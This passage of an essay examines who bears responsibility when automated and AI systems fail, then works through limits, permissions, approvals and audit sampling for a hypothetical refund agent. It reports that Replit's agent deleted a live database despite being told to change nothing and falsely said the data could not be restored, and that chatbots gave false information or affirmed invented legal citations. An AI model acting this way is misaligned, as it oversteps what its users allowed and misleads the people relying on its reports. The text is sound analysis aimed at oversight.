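In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court to vacate the verdict and reject any duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for free enterprise, objected only to the punitive damages. It argued that Tesla had met industry standards and worked to reduce misuse,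 and that someone else was mostly at fault. It also cited a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages against Tesla on facts the foundation considered similar.

Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have enforced the limit in the manual, but it might not have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that the restriction would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone anyway. Suspending Autopilot for a driver with 23 strikeouts would have addressed the known problem more directly. McGee testified that he "trusted the technology too much", and a suspension could have corrected that.

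The jury's division of responsibility reflects who had control better than the outcome in Tempe did, though no calculation could show that Tesla's share was 33% rather than 25% or 45%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that juries may no longer accept a defence that simply blames the driver, even if the award is later reduced.

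### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was a simple automated system, with no machine learning, that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the department took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, a method called income averaging.

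Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost the job, and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other 13. Averaging spreads this income over the year, giving A$500 a fortnight. The person now appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits, and the system calculates a debt.

Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for records. Under Robodebt, people who received a notice had to show that the debt was wrong, even though the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year and few people keep payslips that long. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ.

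The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme, as used, did not produce accurate results or comply with the law on calculating income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of the scheme as a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The trade publication Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

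Those people had no control over the method and bore most of the harm for years. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and then prime minister Scott Morrison apologised, according to an overview of the findings by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

Requiring an officer to approve each notice would not have been enough, because officers who merely approved averaged figures would have produced the same unlawful debts. If a proper check took half an hour, 20,000 notices a week would have needed about 267 full-time officers, which helps explain why a scheme designed to save money did without them. A better arrangement would have used the software only to find mismatches, and required the department to establish what a person had earned in each fortnight before it claimed any money. The most important human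 decision came earlier, when officials and ministers had to ask whether the method was legal. The Commission thought it remarkable how little interest they had shown in the question.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer was that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling. Air Canada did not allow this and refused the refund. Moffatt claimed C$880, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

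According to Business Law Today, the airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The airline also argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The tribunal said the airline was "in effect" calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, which it described as a "remarkable submission". Many accounts attribute the separate-entity wording to Air Canada, but the passage quoted by Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, shows that it was the tribunal's. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to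 pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

This is a small case and a weak precedent for difficult questions about AI. According to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024), an employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody presented evidence on how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. But the roles were clear enough without that evidence. Air Canada chose to answer customers through a chatbot, could test its answers, and could correct them. Moffatt could have followed the link, but had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another.

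Making the airline pay also gives it a reason to check what the chatbot tells people about refunds, or to send those questions to an employee.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

The best-known early case of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. One of the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research in 2023, and a colleague signed the resulting brief without checking it. The brief cited court decisions that did not exist. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and relied on its answer that they were. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the citations after the court questioned them.

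Such cases are no longer rare. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, which contained more than 500 decisions from around the world by the end of 2025. Many involved people representing themselves, so the total does not measure carelessness among lawyers.

Some courts have imposed penalties heavier than small fines. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. One had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and the other two had put their names to the filings. The judge thought fines had not been enough to deter others. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated.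 The court did not award the opposing side legal costs for dealing with the fabrications, partly because that side's lawyers had not reported the false citations.

In these cases, the person nearest the error took the blame and deserved it. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it and can look up every case it cites. Checking 20 cases at five minutes each takes less than two hours. Vasquez had to stay alert through long periods when nothing happened, whereas a lawyer can check a finished document at any time before filing it.

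The provider also had some control, since it could design its product to link each citation to a legal database. The links would expose invented cases but not real ones that the brief misdescribes, so the lawyer would still have to read each cited case. Firms can also assign the check to a named person, which might have helped in Alabama, where several lawyers seem to have relied on one another. Clients have the least control because few can tell a real citation from a false one, yet they may pay for the brief and lose time or credibility in court over it.

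### The COMPAS score in *State v. Loomis*

Sometimes a system's output is genuine but is used for a purpose the system wasn't built for. In 2013 Eric Loomis was charged in Wisconsin in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. His pre-sentencing report included COMPAS scores that classified him as at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

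COMPAS was designed to help corrections departments decide matters such as what treatment and supervision an offender needs, not to help judges choose a sentence. Its scores compare an offender with groups of similar people, and the company that made it kept secret how it weighted the factors. Loomis could check whether the facts about him were correct, but not how much each one counted.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, as described earlier, but set limits for future cases. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports containing the scores must carry written warnings, including that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing, that its method is secret, and that some studies raise the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

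A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score may be too high for some groups, but not whether to discount it by a tenth or ignore it. Nobody can tell from the sentence a judge imposes how much the words "high risk" influenced it. It would have been better to leave the scores out of the report and give them, after sentencing, to the officials who plan treatment and supervision. If Wisconsin wanted judges to use the scores, it could first have tested them for that purpose and made the method open to challenge.

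The judge kept full formal responsibility, but Loomis bore the consequences of any error and the maker of COMPAS bore none. No one can say whether the scores harmed Loomis, since a judge without them might also have given him six years.

### Replit's agent and the deleted database

An AI agent can also act outside its user's intentions without anyone choosing a new purpose for it. Replit sells software with an agent that writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. While testing it over several days in July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent still ran a command that deleted his application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

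Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted the data and said this was unacceptable and should never be possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The company also began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and said it was working on easier restoration and on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

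Nobody seriously disputed the deletion, but people disagreed about how much could be recovered and who was at fault. The agent had produced a message that the data could not be restored, but Replit's rollback function worked when Lemkin tried it. Some programmers blamed Lemkin for letting an experimental tool reach live data. Lemkin replied that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze on changes. Masad's account largely supports Lemkin on this point, because a customer can hardly be blamed for not using a separation that the product did not yet provide by default.

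When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent generated text about having panicked and made a catastrophic error of judgement. Many news reports presented this as a confession. But a language model can produce a plausible account of an action that does not describe its actual cause, and the agent's message about recovery had just proved false. Accepting the "confession" as an explanation would also have treated the machine as answerable. The useful explanation was that the agent had permission to delete live data and the instruction not to do so was given only in a chat.

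Lemkin controlled the instructions and could have kept a separate backup, while Replit controlled what the agent could do. Replit's remedy was to protect the data through permissions rather than instructions. This is the better allocation of responsibility because permissions work even when the agent does not follow instructions.

### Patterns across the cases

The person nearest to a failure usually has the last chance to prevent it, but the organisation has had many earlier ones. Vasquez had about two seconds to brake, while Uber had five months to reconsider using a single operator. An inquiry that looks only at the final moments will therefore nearly always find an operator at fault. Inquiries need to go back at least to the decision to use the system in that way.

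Several organisations also relied on written limits that the systems did not enforce. Tesla relied on its manual, Uber on a rule against using phones, and the Wisconsin court on warnings. Lemkin's instruction to the agent had the same weakness. Such limits make it easier to assign blame afterwards, but they prevent harm only if people and software follow them.

Whether it is fair to blame the person who should have checked depends largely on how hard the check was. The lawyers could have looked up their citations in an afternoon. McGee could have looked at the road, but Tesla knew he often did not. Robodebt's recipients had to find payslips from years earlier to disprove a calculation the department should never have made. Many of the people who suffered most, including Herzberg, Benavides and Angulo, had no role in operating the system.

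These cases cannot show how common such failures are. They are known because something went wrong and somebody sued, investigated or complained, and they appear here because responsibility was in dispute. Even Charlotin's count of more than 500 court decisions gives no failure rate, because the rate depends on how many filings were prepared with AI. 500 would be 1% of 50,000 such filings, but 0.01% of 5 million. Courts also miss some false citations, and nobody keeps a comparable list of errors that a person or an AI caught in time.

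## How an organisation can define intended use and keep to it

An organisation can avoid relying on unenforced limits by writing down the intended use precisely enough to decide whether real cases fall within it, and then building as many of the limits as it can into the system.

Suppose an online shop for household goods receives 2,000 refund requests a day and wants an AI agent to deal with most of them. The agent can read the customer's message, look up the order and pay money back. The shop wants it to pay small refunds without approval, prepare medium ones for staff to approve, and leave large ones to staff.

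### A statement that settles cases

A first draft of the intended use might read, "The assistant supports customer service with refunds and related tasks, under appropriate human oversight." In the assistant's first week, the shop will have to decide whether it may pay €80 as an apology for a late delivery, answer a customer who writes in Polish, help the marketing department identify customers who return too much, or refund €900 for a fridge. The draft is so broad that two careful employees could disagree about all four.

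A usable statement covers ten things.

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Handle refund requests for goods that are faulty, missing or returned within 30 days |
| Users | The refunds team; customers write to the agent but cannot change its settings |
| People affected | Customers, including those it refuses, and people who received the goods as a gift |
| Inputs | The customer's message and photos, the order record and the warehouse's record of returns |
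| Operating conditions | Requests in English or German, while the order and warehouse systems are both working |
| Excluded uses | Goodwill payments; scoring or blocking customers; any promise about future refunds |
| Decisions kept for people | Approval of refunds above €100 and up to €500; the whole decision above €500; any complaint about a refusal |
| Tests passed | 1,500 past requests with the current model version: 2% of refunds paid wrongly, 3% of refusals wrong |
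| Named owner | Anna Weber, head of refunds, who can switch the agent off |
| Events that trigger review | A new model version, tool or language; seven errors in a weekly sample; otherwise every six months |

With this version, the answers are easy. The apology payment and the marketing request are excluded uses, and the Polish message and the fridge case go to a person. If the shop later wants the agent to handle Polish, somebody has to test it in Polish first and then change the entry.

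The test results belong in the statement because they apply only to the conditions of the test. If the 1,500 past requests all came from spring and summer, the shop knows little about how the AI would perform in January, when people return Christmas presents without a receipt.

The owner has to be a person, since an AI system can't be held responsible. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed "Human–AI Integration Framework" for teams that work with AI, has as its first principle that every AI output must have a named human owner. Bara argues that teams otherwise settle ownership through informal norms, which leave it unclear who is responsible just when something has gone wrong. The Japanese ministries MIC and METI give similar advice in the appendix to their current AI Guidelines for Business. According to their *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026), the appendix includes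 a worksheet for planning specific measures. A company should decide who is responsible before filling it in, and should enter a date for the next review.

Customers need a shorter version. In the full appendix, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI recommend that business users publish a policy covering the fact that they use AI, the scope and method of use, the basis for its outputs, the risks and a contact point. They also recommend that businesses give notice again if the AI's behaviour changes. The ministries let businesses weigh whether and how to disclose this information if they use AI to detect fraud or if disclosure could invite abuse. The shop could therefore tell customers that an AI handles small refunds without publishing the exact limit.

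The operating conditions may soon need another entry, stating whether the shop's agent may deal with customers' AI agents at all. If customers start using their own agents to claim refunds, the shop's agent will be negotiating with software that can send hundreds of polite, well-argued requests overnight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, discusses AI agents that pass tasks to other agents as well as to people. Tomašev and colleagues worry that in a long chain each agent will carry out any request that doesn't break a fixed rule, so that a small misunderstanding at the start spreads unnoticed. They want agents to stop and question an ambiguous request or ask a person to confirm it.

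### What the agent may do alone

If staff had to approve all 2,000 requests at four minutes each, they would need about 133 hours a day, or roughly 18 people working seven and a half hours. If they approve only the 5% between €100 and €500, they have 100 requests, which take 6 hours 40 minutes. The 1% above €500 add another 20 requests, which take five hours at 15 minutes each.

The shop can estimate where the lower limit should be with the same reasoning as in the deferral rule, taking money as the loss. If an hour of staff time costs €30, a four-minute review costs €2. If the agent wrongly pays 2% of refunds, reviewing a refund of value R saves at most 0.02 × R on average, which exceeds €2 only when R is above €100. If reviewers notice only half of the wrong refunds, the break-even point doubles to €200.

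That calculation covers only the shop's money. A wrongful refusal saves the shop €80 and costs the customer €80, so a limit based on the shop's losses would never send the case to a person. The statement therefore assigns complaints about refusals to staff, whatever the amount.

In the appendix, the ministries combine the Conference's five criteria for human intervention with the three circumstances it had listed under fairness. The resulting eight examples still have no weights. For refunds, most of them support dividing cases by amount, because a mistake about a kettle is minor and a customer can wait a day for a person to review a claim for a fridge.

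The rule on handovers also appears there in a weaker form. The ministries expect business users only to know in advance who is responsible at each stage.

Version 1.2 is the first edition to cover AI agents. It advises providers to build in human judgement, sorting the matters that need it by importance and choosing carefully among them. A newsletter from the law firm Kitahama, *The "AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)" for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026), stresses that a person need not always decide. But Kitahama thinks that if a company recognises a serious risk, leaves out the human step and then has an accident, the omission could help establish its liability. Another law firm, Oh-Ebashi (2026), describes the general approach as assessing the risks of each use, sorting them into levels such as high, medium and low, and planning measures for each level, as the shop does in a simple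 way with its three price bands.

But price is a crude measure of risk, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest two others the shop could use. The first is whether somebody can undo the action. They want stricter controls on irreversible actions, such as sending an email, executing a trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. A bank transfer to a customer is hard to recover, so the shop could hold each payment for 24 hours before releasing it. That would give it a day to reverse the agent's mistakes, but refunds would be slower.

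The second is how easily somebody can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until each part has a result that the delegator can verify. Most of a refund request splits well:

- whether the order exists;
- whether the customer sent the item back within 30 days;
- whether the warehouse has scanned it in;
- whether the amount is no more than the customer paid.

Ordinary software can check all of these. The agent still has to understand the message and judge, say, whether a photo shows a crack or a shadow. That judgement is harder to verify, so reviewers should spend their time on it. Tomašev and colleagues also accept that elaborate controls aren't worthwhile for short, low-stakes tasks with a predictable outcome, and refunding €3 for a missing sponge fits that description.

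A different framework starts from the role of the person. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington define five levels of agent autonomy by what is left for the user to do. Here is how they might look in the refunds team:

| User's role | What the member of staff does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Handles the request and asks the agent to find the order or draft a reply |
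| Collaborator | Shares the work with the agent, and either can take over a part |
| Consultant | Lets the agent lead, and answers its questions about, say, a type of damage |
| Approver | Steps in only when the agent needs permission or gets stuck |
| Observer | Watches the results and can stop the agent |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is, so the same agent can put the same employee in different roles. Anna Weber's staff are observers for a €40 refund, approvers for a €300 one and operators for the fridge. It helps to tell them which role they have in each case, because an employee who treats every case as an approval will soon be overwhelmed, and one who treats every case as observation will approve a €300 refund without checking it.

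### Contracts and instructions

The shop's contract with its supplier can specify what the agent is for, what the supplier must disclose and who pays for which failures. The ministries' outline distinguishes three types of AI contract: use of a general-purpose service, customisation, and new development. A shop that commissions its own agent can write the refund limits and the tests into the contract. A shop that subscribes to a general-purpose service will mostly have to accept the supplier's terms, though it may get notice of model changes. The appendix advises the parties to define service levels with objective measures, starting with those where a failure would do the most damage to the business.

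A contract with the supplier can't stop a payment as it happens, but it gives the shop a claim afterwards and perhaps gives the supplier a reason to be careful. It also may not protect the shop against claims from its own customers. Kitahama notes that Japan has no established theory even on whether a contract that an AI agent makes without authorisation binds the agent's user. Air Canada could not disown its chatbot's answer, and the shop shouldn't assume that it could disown a refund its agent had promised.

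Internal usage policies have a similar weakness. A rule that the marketing department may not use the agent to score customers works only on people who have read it and intend to follow it.

The shop can also instruct the model directly: "Do not refund more than €100. If the customer seems distressed, offer a conversation with a member of staff." Instructions are easy to write and can cover matters that no software rule could, such as what counts as distressed. But the model may misread them or lose track of them in a long exchange, as when Replit's agent deleted a live database after Lemkin had told it to change nothing. A customer can also try to override them by writing that the limit is now €5,000. Attacks through ordinary language are among the risks the ministries added in Version 1.2, according to their March 2026 slides. Instructions are therefore suitable for guiding tone and judgement,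 but they should not be the only limit on payments.

### Tools and permissions

A limit is firmer when the agent has no means of breaking it. The appendix recommends allow-lists, which let an agent connect only to tools and systems approved in advance. It also recommends least privilege, an old computer security rule that gives each user and system only the permissions its work requires.

For the refund agent, the payment service would reject any payment above €100 unless a member of staff had approved it with their own login. It would also reject a second refund for the same item. The agent could read order records but not change or delete them, and it would have no access to full card numbers. Even if a customer persuaded the agent that the limit was €5,000, the payment service would still reject an unapproved refund above €100.

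A limit on single payments leaves two gaps. A customer could split a €450 order into five claims of €90, so the shop also needs a limit for each order and each customer. The agent could also make errors on many small refunds at once. Suppose small refunds normally total about €47,000 a day. If a faulty update made the agent pay €100 on each of the day's 1,880 small requests, the shop would lose up to €188,000. A daily cap of €60,000 would stop the payments much earlier, but it would also delay refunds to honest customers on an unusually busy day.

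An agent can stay within its permissions and still issue a wrong refund, such as €80 for a kettle that works perfectly. Permissions also tend to grow. If somebody lets the agent send email so that it can send return labels, it can then write to anyone about anything. The owner should have to approve each new permission, and a narrower version, such as a tool that sends only return labels and only to the address on the order, is usually worth the extra work.

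Cutting permissions also has drawbacks. If the agent can't see the warehouse record, it has to ask the customer whether the parcel has arrived, which annoys the customer and makes it easier for them to lie.

### Approval, and what people do with it

Requiring a person's approval adds judgement that permissions alone can't provide, but only if the person considers each request. The best field data come from programming, where agents have been in heavy use the longest. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users who approve so many requests have little reason to expect that the next one will be bad.

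Anthropic also found that experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approve each step in advance. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

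These users were mostly programmers who could watch the work and test the result, whereas a refunds clerk sees only a finished proposal and may never find out that the kettle worked. More interruptions also don't prove better oversight, because the data don't show how many harmful actions the users missed. The figures suggest that if a shop asks for approval of everything, many people will look for a way to switch the requests off.

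With 100 approvals a day, the shop has time to review each request properly, and it can check that staff do so. At four minutes each, the queue takes 6 hours 40 minutes. If the logged time is only 33 minutes, staff spent an average of 20 seconds on each request and probably read little more than the amount. The shop can also insert a few requests with known errors, as described earlier, to check whether reviewers catch them.

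Bara describes a further difficulty, the "validation paradox". Organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, but finding a confidently stated mistake in polished work requires those same people. Because the work looks finished, it tends to get less scrutiny than a colleague's draft. Managers also forget to plan for the hours it takes to check what the AI produced in seconds.

The appendix repeats the Conference's advice to specify in advance what the person must judge. For a €300 refund, the screen could list three questions for the reviewer: does the photo show the product in the order, does the damage fit the customer's description, and has the customer made similar claims before? It should show the photo and the order next to these questions rather than put the agent's reasons first. According to the ministries' slides, those reasons may be plausible without revealing how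 the model reached its decision, so a reviewer who reads only them is checking only whether the text is convincing.

### Logs, samples and the decision to pull back

Nobody approves the 1,880 small refund requests beforehand, so the shop has to rely on checks afterwards. The appendix advises providers to decide what the logs are for, how often and how precisely the system records events, how long it keeps them, who may see them, how to protect them from tampering and how to synchronise different systems' clocks. Business users should arrange to manage logs before they start using the AI, review them regularly and report abnormal operations at once. They should also delete redundant logs, since a complete record of customers' complaints is a privacy risk.

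A log that nobody reads prevents nothing, and nobody can read 1,880 entries a day. A random sample is enough for many purposes. If 2% of refunds are wrong, the chance that a single random refund is right is 0.98, and the chance that all of n are right is 0.98 to the power n. This falls below 5% at n = 149:

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95

So a sample of 149 refunds gives a 95% chance of catching at least one error. Checking them at four minutes each takes about ten hours a week. The sample has to be random, because if staff pick the refunds that look odd, they may find more errors but can't estimate how many there are among the rest.

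The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If reviewers notice only 70% of the wrong refunds in the sample, the chance of catching one falls to 88%, and the shop would need to review 213 refunds to bring it back to 95%. If only 0.2% of refunds are wrong, the sample has to include 1,497 refunds, or about 100 hours of work, even if reviewers recognise every error. A payment limit protects much better than an audit against a rare but very expensive mistake. A sample of refunds contains no refusals, so the shop needs a second sample to find customers whom the agent wrongly turned away.

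At the tested error rate of 2%, the shop should expect about three errors in every sample, so a single error is little evidence of a problem. The statement of intended use therefore sets the trigger at seven errors. If the true rate is still 2%, seven or more would turn up by chance in only about 3% of weeks. If the rate had risen to 6%, they would turn up in about 80% of weeks. The shop will sometimes react to a chance result and sometimes catch a real rise a week late, but it won't have to argue each time about whether the numbers look worrying.

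An organisation also has to know what it will do when the trigger is reached. Bara's framework includes levels of autonomy with measurable criteria for moving a task up or down, so that a team can take back work it has delegated. The refund agent could lose the right to pay more than €50 without approval until somebody finds the cause. If that moves 300 requests a day into the approval queue, staff will need another 20 hours a day, and the shop has to know where those hours would come from, or the owner will be tempted to explain away the seven errors.

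Some events require stopping the AI completely. The appendix lists first steps after harm or a security breach: return to an earlier version or switch to a substitute system, stop the AI, disconnect it from the network, find out what happened, and inform those concerned. Refunds can wait for a day, so the shop can stop the AI first and investigate afterwards. It should practise this once, at least to find out whether anyone besides Anna Weber knows how to do it.

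### How much of this anyone has tested

None of the three research frameworks comes with evidence that organisations using it make fewer mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal to inform future protocols between agents, and some parts, such as markets where agents bid for tasks, go far beyond what a shop needs. The five user roles are a way to describe and choose designs. Bara demonstrates HAIF with an invented product team and leaves field studies to future work. Bara also acknowledges a problem that no study has yet solved: as the AI performs better, checking its work becomes harder to justify, even though the organisation depends more on that checking.

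The Japanese appendix is closer to practice. It describes how ten companies, including Fujitsu, SoftBank and IBM, and the city of Kobe govern their AI. These examples are useful, but the organisations describe their own work, and nobody has compared them with similar organisations that took a different approach. The ministries present their methods as examples too.

The separate parts have a better record than the frameworks that combine them. Least privilege has been standard in computer security for decades, and factories have long used random samples to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, a practice that Bara adapts. Reviewers' approval has the weakest record, as the experiments on people working with AI showed. A shop with limited money should therefore start with the payment limits and the weekly sample, and treat approval of medium refunds as unproven until it has tested it.

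### If the system can do almost anything

Critics can object that all this suits a refund agent but not the systems most organisations buy. On this view, a general-purpose model has no intended use that anyone could write down, because its maker can't list what people will do with it and much of its value lies in uses nobody planned. A list of purposes would either be too long to exclude anything or leave out the best ideas.

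This is a good argument against expecting the maker to define one narrow purpose for the model, but the shop can still define one for its own deployment. The model behind the refund agent may also write poems and explain tax law for the supplier's other customers. The shop can write down that its agent answers people who want their money back, and that it has access to orders, returns and a payment service with a €100 limit.

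Japan applies the same idea to its own ministries. The government approved a revised guideline on generative AI on 12 June 2026, replacing a first version from May 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines* (2026), each ministry must promote the use of generative AI while assessing the risks of specific uses. A Chief AI Officer manages the ministry's systems centrally, from planning and procurement to operation. The officer and the planners assess each project's risk with a standard tool. If a project is likely to be high-risk, the officer reports it to an advisory board, with its objectives, measures to reduce risk and quality assurance plan.

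A ministry could therefore use one language model to summarise meetings and sort benefit claims, and receive a different assessment for each use. The guideline is binding in a way the advice to businesses is not, because it governs the state's own procurement and use of AI. How much it achieves will depend on whether the board changes or stops projects, or mainly files the reports.

The reply is weaker when the deployment is general. If the shop gives all its employees a chatbot for whatever they find useful, a list of purposes would be hopeless. The shop can still specify which data employees may enter, which actions the chatbot can take and which decisions it may not influence, such as hiring or dismissal. It can also require a separate statement once a use becomes regular and affects other people. An employee who asks the chatbot to improve one reply to a customer needs no such statement.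 If the whole team starts pasting in refund requests and following the answers, the shop has a second refund agent without the first one's payment limits, sample or owner.

Such unofficial uses are common. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, for instance by uploading company information to public tools. Two thirds had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 57% had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own.

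People may under-report such behaviour, and some of the violations were probably harmless, but an organisation that watches only its approved systems will miss much of its actual AI use. Stricter bans could make this worse by giving employees another reason to hide what they do. The shop would probably learn more by offering an approved tool as good as the public ones and letting staff register a new use in ten minutes, with a form that asks for the same ten items. Someone who wants to use AI for warranty claims could then copy the refund agent's statement and change the entries that differ. The entry for tests passed would be blank, so the first job would be to test the new use.
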